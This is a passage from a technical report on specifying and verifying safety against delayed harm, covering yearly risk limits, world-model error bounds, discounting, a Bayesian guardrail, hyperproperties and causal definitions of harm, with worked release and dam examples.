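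The last column shows a weakness of the unbounded limit. A yearly risk of 0.1% divided by the number of the year also makes harm certain in the long run, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. A limit of 10% for all time would rule it out but allow the risk that shrinks by 1% a year. Yet the total chance of harm is lower with the risk in the last column for more than 10⁴³ years, far longer than anyone could plan for.

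Latency adds a further problem, which is that a yearly limit has to count each risk in some year. Suppose there is one release a year from year 0, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting no remedy in time and causing harm fifteen years later. If the limit counts harm in the year it occurs, the risk is zero in years 0 to 14, even though the fifteen releases in those years already bring the probability of later harm to

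1 − 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 1.5%.

A limit that counts the risk in the year of the release makes this visible from year 0.

### Errors that accumulate in a world model

The same arithmetic gives a bound for guaranteed safe AI, with errors of the world model in place of harms. Suppose a verifier has proved that a requirement holds in the model for n steps. Suppose also that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it goes wrong with probability at most ε. Then the requirement holds in the real world for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

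1. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. If it was right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)².
3. Continuing in this way, it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
4. If it is right at all n steps, the proof applies to the real world, and the requirement holds.

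The guarantee depends on the condition "if the model has been right so far". If ε is only the overall probability of an error at each step, errors at different steps could occur in different histories, and the guaranteed probability of no error over n steps drops to 1 − nε. With ε = 1% and 100 steps, that is 0 instead of 37%.

As n grows, the model must be more accurate to keep the same guarantee. A 99% guarantee over the fifteen years of the release example requires an ε of at most 0.067% a year, and over 10,000 years it requires at most about one in a million a year. The length of a step matters too, because an ε of 1% per day leaves a guarantee of less than 3% after one year. And n has to include the latency. If a system acts for one year but its release can do harm in year 15, an ε of 1% a year gives a guarantee of 86%, rather than the 99% obtained by counting only the year in which it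 acts.

The bound suits errors that arise as the world gradually drifts away from the model, as when new technologies or institutions appear. A fixed mistake, such as a remedy period of five years in the model and three in reality, doesn't fit the bound because it exists from the start and doesn't become more likely each year. If people are 95% sure of the remedy period, this doubt lowers the guarantee to 95% once, whether the proof covers fifteen years or fifteen thousand. A guarantee for all time can therefore still be useful, but only if the risk of new errors, like the risk of harm itself, shrinks quickly enough.

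### Discounting later harm

Discounting is a gradual alternative to a time window. At a rate of 3% a year, harm in year t has the weight

1 ÷ 1.03ᵗ.

Harm in year 15 keeps 64% of its weight, and harm a century away about 5%.

Discounting also makes harm easier to measure. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* calls a measure discounting if, for any tolerance, there is a number n such that two executions with the same first n letters always have values within that tolerance. With numerical values and finitely many letters, the extended version proves that these are exactly the measures that are both safety and co-safety properties. If at most 1,000 people can die in a year, all deaths after year n add at most

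1,000 ÷ (0.03 × 1.03ⁿ)

to the discounted total. An observer therefore knows the total to within about 1,734 after 100 years and to within about 0.01 after 500. Without discounting, the total would remain open forever. Henzinger and colleagues show that a monitor with finitely many states can track such a measure as precisely as one likes.

Discounting also limits the weight of a constant risk. A risk of 0.1% a year makes harm certain in the long run, but at a discount rate of 3% a year, the expected weight of that harm is 0.001 ÷ 0.031, or about 3.2% of the weight of immediate harm.

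The economic case for discounting is strongest when money can compensate for the damage. At 3% interest, a developer could pay for 1,000 dollars' worth of damage a century from now by setting aside 52 dollars today. This assumes that someone keeps the fund safe until then and pays it out to the right people.

The argument doesn't carry over to deaths, because a fund can't bring anyone back. A person who dies in year 100 loses as much as one who dies today, and it is hard to see why the date alone should make the death count for a twentieth as much. Discounting also makes delay look like an improvement. Suppose engineers change a design so that it kills 1,000 people in year 100 instead of year 15. The change saves nobody, but the discounted total falls by 92%, from 642 to 52.

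A cap on the discounted total can even permit harm that never ends. With a cap of 100 discounted deaths, an execution with no harm through year 197 and 1,000 deaths every year after that stays under the cap, because its discounted total is less than 99.

Some discounting is justified despite the objection. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that an unrelated event ends the danger for good, harm planned for year 100 is only about 90% likely to happen, so it is reasonable to give it 90% of its weight. This corrects for probability rather than time, and the reduction is far smaller than at a rate of 3%. Over such periods the choice of rate matters a great deal, since harm a century away keeps 37% of its weight at 1% a year and less than 1% at 5%. For deaths, if there is a limit on the undiscounted probability of harm and an explicit time horizon, people can at least see what they have decided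 to ignore.

### A Bayesian guardrail

All these calculations take the probability of harm as given. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a gatekeeper could limit this probability without knowing which theory of the world is true. They represent harm as a variable H that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of severity. The developer needs a source of data that carries information about harm, but doesn't need a formula for it. Bengio and colleagues leave building this source to future work.

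The gatekeeper starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It then ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Before each action, it calculates the probability of harm under each remaining theory and blocks the action if the highest of these exceeds a threshold C.

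The main theorem says when this is cautious enough. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step t and in every context x:

P(Hₜ = 1 | data, true theory, x) ≤ the highest P(Hₜ = 1 | data, theory, x) among the theories kept.

Unlike (1 − ε)ⁿ, the probability 1 − δ doesn't shrink with time, because it covers all steps at once. But the theorem limits only the risk of each decision, and these risks add up. In the experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level counted as harm and ended the episode. When C was 10%, harm often occurred even with a gatekeeper that knew the true theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action carried a 10% risk, the probability of harm over a 25-step episode would be about 93%.

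Whether the bound covers delayed harm depends on what H stands for. In the worked example, the gatekeeper judges an action by the state that immediately follows it. A release leads to U₀, the state at the end of year 0, in which no harm has occurred, so this gatekeeper would permit it. The theorem also allows H to mean "this action leads to harm at some time", in which case the bound would cover harm in year 15.

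This H is hard to learn about from data because observers don't see its value for fifteen years. Suppose the gatekeeper assigns equal probability to two theories, one in which an unremedied release causes harm in year 15 and one in which it never does. Ten years of data leave the probabilities at 50% each. With δ = 10%, α has to be below 5%, so the gatekeeper keeps both theories and evaluates every release using the more pessimistic one. This caution is appropriate for a delayed harm, but it would block a harmless release for as long as a harmful one. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems.

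Their simpler theorem, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, doesn't resolve this because it assumes that different theories predict different distributions of observations. Both theorems also assume that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. If nobody has thought of a mechanism that takes fifteen years to cause harm, it may be missing from every theory on the list, and the gatekeeper can then approve the release without a valid bound on the risk.

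## When the specification says that harm "results"

A limit on the probability that an action leads to harm depends on what "leads to" means. In the release example the meaning is clear, because only an unremedied release can cause harm. Suppose instead that an earthquake can cause the same harm, and that one does so in year 12 without any release. The execution violates "never harm" (G ¬harm), so a developer who did nothing fails the requirement. The requirement "no harm results from the developer's acts" avoids this problem, but it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

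A single execution doesn't show what would have happened without the release. Under the original rules, the execution with no remedy would have had no harm if there had been no release. Under other rules, an earthquake would have caused harm in year 15 anyway. The execution is identical in both cases, but the release makes a difference only under the original rules.

Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, prove that no set of executions can express that something is a cause. Adapted to the release, their argument compares two models:

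- Model A allows two executions. One has a release and harm in year 15, and the other has no release but still has harm in year 15.
- Model B allows both of these and a third execution, with neither release nor harm.

By their definition, the release is a cause of the harm in model B, because harm can fail to occur without it. It is not a cause in model A. Suppose a model has some property P exactly when the release is a cause in that model. P would contain every execution of model B, and therefore every execution of model A. The release would then be a cause in model A too, which is false.

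### Hyperproperties

A requirement that compares executions is a hyperproperty, as are the prompt requirements that set one time limit for all executions. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty H as a set of sets of executions. A system satisfies H if the set of all its executions is a member of H, written Traces(system) ∈ H.

One of their examples from computer security is observational determinism. Some users may see only a system's public data. If two executions start in states that look the same to these users, the executions must look the same to them throughout. Suppose a payroll program starts twice with the same public data but different secret salaries, and then prints different public reports. The reports reveal something about the salaries. Nobody could detect this leak from one execution, since the program might print the same report whatever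 the salaries are, but finite records of the two executions are enough.

To define safety for hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider replace the bad prefix with a finite set M of finite sequences. They write M ≤ T if every sequence in M is a prefix of some execution in T. A hyperproperty S is a *safety hyperproperty* if

∀T ∉ S: ∃M: M ≤ T ∧ (∀T′: M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ S).

If k sequences are always enough to show a violation, S is *k-safety*, so observational determinism is 2-safety. A hyperproperty is a *liveness hyperproperty* if every finite set M of finite sequences can be extended to satisfy it. As with properties, every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

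Clarkson and Schneider also prove that a verifier can check a k-safety hyperproperty by running k copies of the system together and checking an ordinary safety property of the combination. Inductive invariants and searches for harmful states therefore still work, though the combined system has many more states. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) adds "for all executions" and "for some execution" to temporal logic, so that one formula can state a requirement about several executions at once.

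### The causal definition of harm

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition of harm for safety specifications. It follows *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022); Halpern is an author of both papers. The definition uses a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine their values. To find what would have happened under a different act, one sets the act's variable to a new value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

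One variable is the outcome. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and the model also contains a default utility d, which represents what is normal in the situation. An act x harms someone if there is an alternative act x′ and an alternative outcome o′ such that

1. the actual outcome o is worse than the default, u(o) < d, and
2. x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and o is worse than o′.

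In simple cases, the causal part of condition 2 means that o′ would have happened if x′ had.

For the release example, let the utility be 0 if harm occurs and 1 if it doesn't, with a default of 1. With no remedy, or with a remedy in year 8, the release harms people because the utility is below the default and would have been 1 without the release. With a remedy in year 3, the utility equals the default, so the release harms nobody.

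These verdicts assume that the outcome covers year 15, not just the first ten years. Beckers and colleagues allow only finitely many variables with finitely many values each. A modeller can therefore record whether harm occurs by some last year, or whether it ever occurs. But if there is no upper limit, the modeller can't record the exact year, which matters a great deal for delayed harm.

### Comparing executions with and without the act

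The following derivation is original to this report. It concerns whether finite records can refute the claim that no harm results from a release in year 0.

The first step is to pair each execution that includes the release with a counterpart that doesn't. Both begin under the same background conditions, such as the state of a geological fault. The letter for year 0 records these conditions, so two records can be matched from the start, as in observational determinism. We write *harm₁* for harm in the execution with the release and *harm₀* for harm in its counterpart.

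**Step 2: compare whether harm occurs.** On one reading, the release is not to blame if harm would have occurred at some time anyway:

F harm₁ → F harm₀.

*Claim.* No finite pair of records refutes this.

*Proof.* Take any finite record with the release and any finite record of its counterpart. The counterpart can continue with harm in the next year. F harm₀ is then true, and the pair satisfies the requirement. ∎

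The requirement is a liveness hyperproperty, because any finite set of finite records can be extended to executions that satisfy it. A pair of executions violates the requirement only if the counterpart stays free of harm forever. So if each record continues with harm in the next year, every pair of the resulting executions satisfies the requirement.

**Step 3: compare when harm occurs.** A stricter reading says that the release must not bring harm forward. Harm must not occur with the release before it has occurred without it:

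(¬harm₁) W harm₀,

where W is the weak until. Harm in the same year is allowed.

*Claim.* Every violation shows in a finite pair of records.

*Proof.* If a pair violates the requirement, harm occurs with the release in some year t, and no harm has occurred without it through year t. Stop both records after year t. Later years can't add an earlier harm to the counterpart, so every continuation violates the requirement too. ∎

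Two finite records are always enough, so the comparison by date is 2-safety.

**Step 4: compare with "never harm".** Each of these requirements implies the next:

G ¬harm₁ ⇒ (¬harm₁) W harm₀ ⇒ (F harm₁ → F harm₀).

The table shows the results for the execution with no remedy, paired with the execution with no release. Continuations may break the rules of the release model, as in the ordinary definition of a bad prefix.

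| Requirement | What can refute it | When it is refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm never occurs | one finite record | year 15 |
| The release does not bring harm forward | a pair of finite records | year 15 |
| If harm occurs with the release, it also occurs without it | no finite pair | never |

Finite records can refute "never harm" whenever it is violated, but they may thus fail to refute a requirement that no harm *results*. Comparing harm by date makes every violation refutable by finite records again. The rules of the release model also do this, because they don't allow harm without a release. The pair of records through year 5 therefore already refutes the requirement under both comparisons.

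Those rules are unrealistic because catastrophes have many causes. Suppose an unrelated catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The counterpart then ends in catastrophe with probability 1, so the requirement in step 2 holds for almost every pair, whatever the release does. A release would pass even if it brought the catastrophe forward to year 15, when without the release it would have come after a thousand years on average.

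If the comparison by date seems too strict, a specification can allow a tolerance of d years, so that harm that occurs in year t with the release must occur by year t + d without the release. This is still a 2-safety property, but the refutation comes later. With a tolerance of ten years, the execution with no remedy fails in year 25 instead of year 15.

A finite pair can refute a requirement even if nobody can observe the pair. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset a system and run it again. Nobody can return the world to year 0 and leave out the release, so the counterpart has to come from a world model or, at best, from a similar place that had no release.

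### Two acts that would each have caused the harm

Suppose two plants each make a release in year 0, nobody remedies either, and each release alone would cause the harm in year 15. If either release is removed, the other still causes the harm in year 15. Each release therefore passes both comparisons, and a regulator who checks the two developers separately would approve both. If the counterpart leaves out both releases, the comparison by date fails in year 15.

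Under the definition used by Beckers and colleagues, the two releases together are a cause, and each is only part of it. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) distinguishes minimal sufficient reasons from contrastive explanations. A minimal sufficient reason is a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the outcome, and here either release is one. A contrastive explanation is a closest execution in which the outcome doesn't happen, and here it omits both releases. The contrastive explanation is more useful for preventing the harm because it shows that stopping one plant is not enough.

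The result changes if the second release would not have caused the harm until year 18 and the harm can occur only once. The first release then brings the harm forward by three years, so it fails the comparison by date but still passes the other one.

Philosophers call such cases preemption. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so a simple comparison of outcomes suggests that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues reply by holding some actual facts fixed while changing the supposed cause. The cannonball did not kill Batman, and if that fact stays fixed, he lives without the heart attack. They add that variables with dates would also solve the problem.

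### A harm that others could have remedied

Suppose the neighbouring country could have remedied the release in years 3 to 5 but did nothing. The release and the neighbour's inaction both meet the causal definition of harm, because a change in either would have prevented the harm. The neighbour's inaction therefore doesn't clear the developer, but the definition doesn't divide responsibility between them.

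Before the release, a verifier has to consider every pair the model allows, including those in which the neighbour does nothing, so the requirement fails unless the model guarantees the remedy.

People disagree about whether the neighbour's inaction should count as harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares an act with a default action instead of a default utility. If the neighbour normally does nothing about foreign releases, its inaction is the default and harms nobody. But if a treaty requires it to act, the default could be a remedy, and inaction then counts as harm.

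Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can itself cause harm. A doctor may follow clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction in the patient. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm, even though the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition gives false positives, because an act can cause an outcome worse than the default without being intuitively harmful.

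### An act that delays one catastrophe and enables another

Now suppose a dam will fail in year 10 and flood a valley unless the substance is released. The substance strengthens the dam permanently but, if nobody remedies its side effects, poisons the valley's water in year 15. If *harm* covers both catastrophes, the release delays harm from year 10 to year 15 and passes both comparisons. If the specification compares each type of catastrophe separately, the release fails, because the poisoning would never have happened without it. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether avoiding one catastrophe can make up for causing another.

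Beckers and colleagues take a position between these two. In their example, an autonomous car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. They say the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse.

For the dam, let the utility be 1 without a catastrophe, 0.5 with the poisoning and 0 with the flood, and let the default be 1. The release harms people, because if we hold the absence of the flood fixed, there is no catastrophe without the release. But it doesn't strictly harm them, because without the release, the flood would have come.

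The verdict depends on which alternatives the model includes. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes the alert and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him. Similarly, the release is strictly harmful if the developer could have repaired the dam with concrete.

### What the world model must supply

To define a counterpart, a world model must specify what replaces the act, which could be no release, a smaller one or a competitor's release. Accurate predictions of what will happen don't supply this, and the model must also specify what stays the same. The same earthquakes should occur in both executions unless the release affects them. The neighbour's remedy can't be copied from one execution to the other, because without a release there is nothing to remedy. The background conditions therefore have to include how the neighbour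 would respond to a release.

When outcomes depend on chance, the probabilities of harm with and without the release may not determine how likely the release is to cause harm. Suppose a world model gives harm a probability of 10% with the release and 10% without it. The release might change nothing, or it might cause harm in one tenth of cases and prevent it in a different tenth. The chance that it causes a harm that would not otherwise have occurred could therefore be anything from 0 to 10%.

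A causal model can determine whether harm results from an act because its equations show how the same chance events would play out under that act and under an alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues include probabilistic causal models among their options for world models, and they allow specifications to contain counterfactual queries and hyperproperties. Their framework can therefore express a requirement that harm not result from an act, but this requirement makes the world model harder to build and check.

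A specification can avoid pairing by comparing probabilities. It could require that, for every year T, harm by year T is no more likely with the release than without it. Checking this takes only the two distributions, but the requirement would permit a release that spares one town and destroys another of the same size.

### Causes in infinite executions

Coenen and colleagues define causes for systems that run indefinitely. The cause is a property of the inputs, such as releases and remedies, and the effect is a property of the outputs, such as harm. On an observed execution, a cause has to meet three conditions:

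1. The execution has both the cause property and the effect property.
2. In each of the closest input sequences without the cause, the effect can fail to occur, if necessary after some outputs are reset to their actual values.
3. No smaller set of input sequences meets the first two conditions.

Sometimes there is no closest alternative. Suppose a plant makes a release every year and each one leads to harm fifteen years later, so that harm recurs forever. Avoiding this effect requires the releases to stop eventually. Stopping after year 100 changes less than stopping after year 99, stopping after year 101 changes even less, and so on without end. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses a version of condition 2 that works here. For every input sequence without the cause, there must be an execution that avoids the effect and is at least as close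 to the actual one as that sequence is.

If closeness depends on which inputs have changed, this version gives a clear answer for the execution with no remedy. The cause of "harm eventually occurs", F harm, is

release ∧ G[1,5] ¬remedy,

a release followed by five years without a remedy. The cause is complete in year 5, ten years before its effect.

A finite record can establish this cause because F harm is a co-safety property. Carelli and colleagues prove that in a finite model, with this measure of closeness, any cause of a co-safety property is itself a co-safety property, and likewise for safety properties. Their result doesn't contradict the derivation above, because it concerns the cause of a given effect within a known model, while the derivation allows for counterparts that no model has ruled out.

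Mixtures of the two classes can behave differently. In one of their examples, adapted here, inspections happen every year. The effect is "inspections never lapse, or they lapse and later resume". The cause is "inspections happen infinitely often", which no finite record can confirm or refute.

*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that constructs the cause from the system, the execution and the effect. Carelli and colleagues show that the resulting automaton can be exponentially large in the size of the system and doubly exponential in the size of the effect, which is a serious obstacle for a detailed model of the world over many years.

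### Failing to benefit and the choice of default

Bradley argues that "harm" is a jumble of ideas and that better-behaved concepts should replace it. Besides preemption, he sees a very serious problem in counterfactual definitions' failure to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, yet Batman hasn't harmed him.

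Beckers and colleagues reply that the default utility makes the distinction. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the outcome isn't below the default. It would be below the default if he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season. Likewise, if the developer could have predicted the earthquake in year 12 but gave no warning, the silence counts as harm only if people were entitled to expect a warning.

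One could object that anyone can now get the verdict they want by choosing a suitable default. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults, and see it as an advantage that their definition shows exactly where they disagree. This is a good reply for a court judging a single case afterwards, but it is less convincing for a specification, because someone has to fix the default before the release and a verifier has to apply it to harms many years later.

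The longer the latency, the harder it is to agree on a default. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than normal in the United States but not in much of Europe, and customs can vary as much across decades as across countries. Other people's decisions in the meantime also affect what would have been normal without the release. After several generations, the people who suffer the harm might never have been born without the release, so there is no alternative life to compare theirs with. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

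Suppose a release reduces a fishery's stocks to 50% of today's level by year 15, and that overfishing would have reduced them to 60% anyway. Utility is the share of today's stocks that remains. If the default is today's level, a utility of 1, the release counts as harmful. But people who start fishing in year 15 may regard 50% as normal. If the default is 0.5 instead, the outcome is not below it, and the release does not count as harming anyone.
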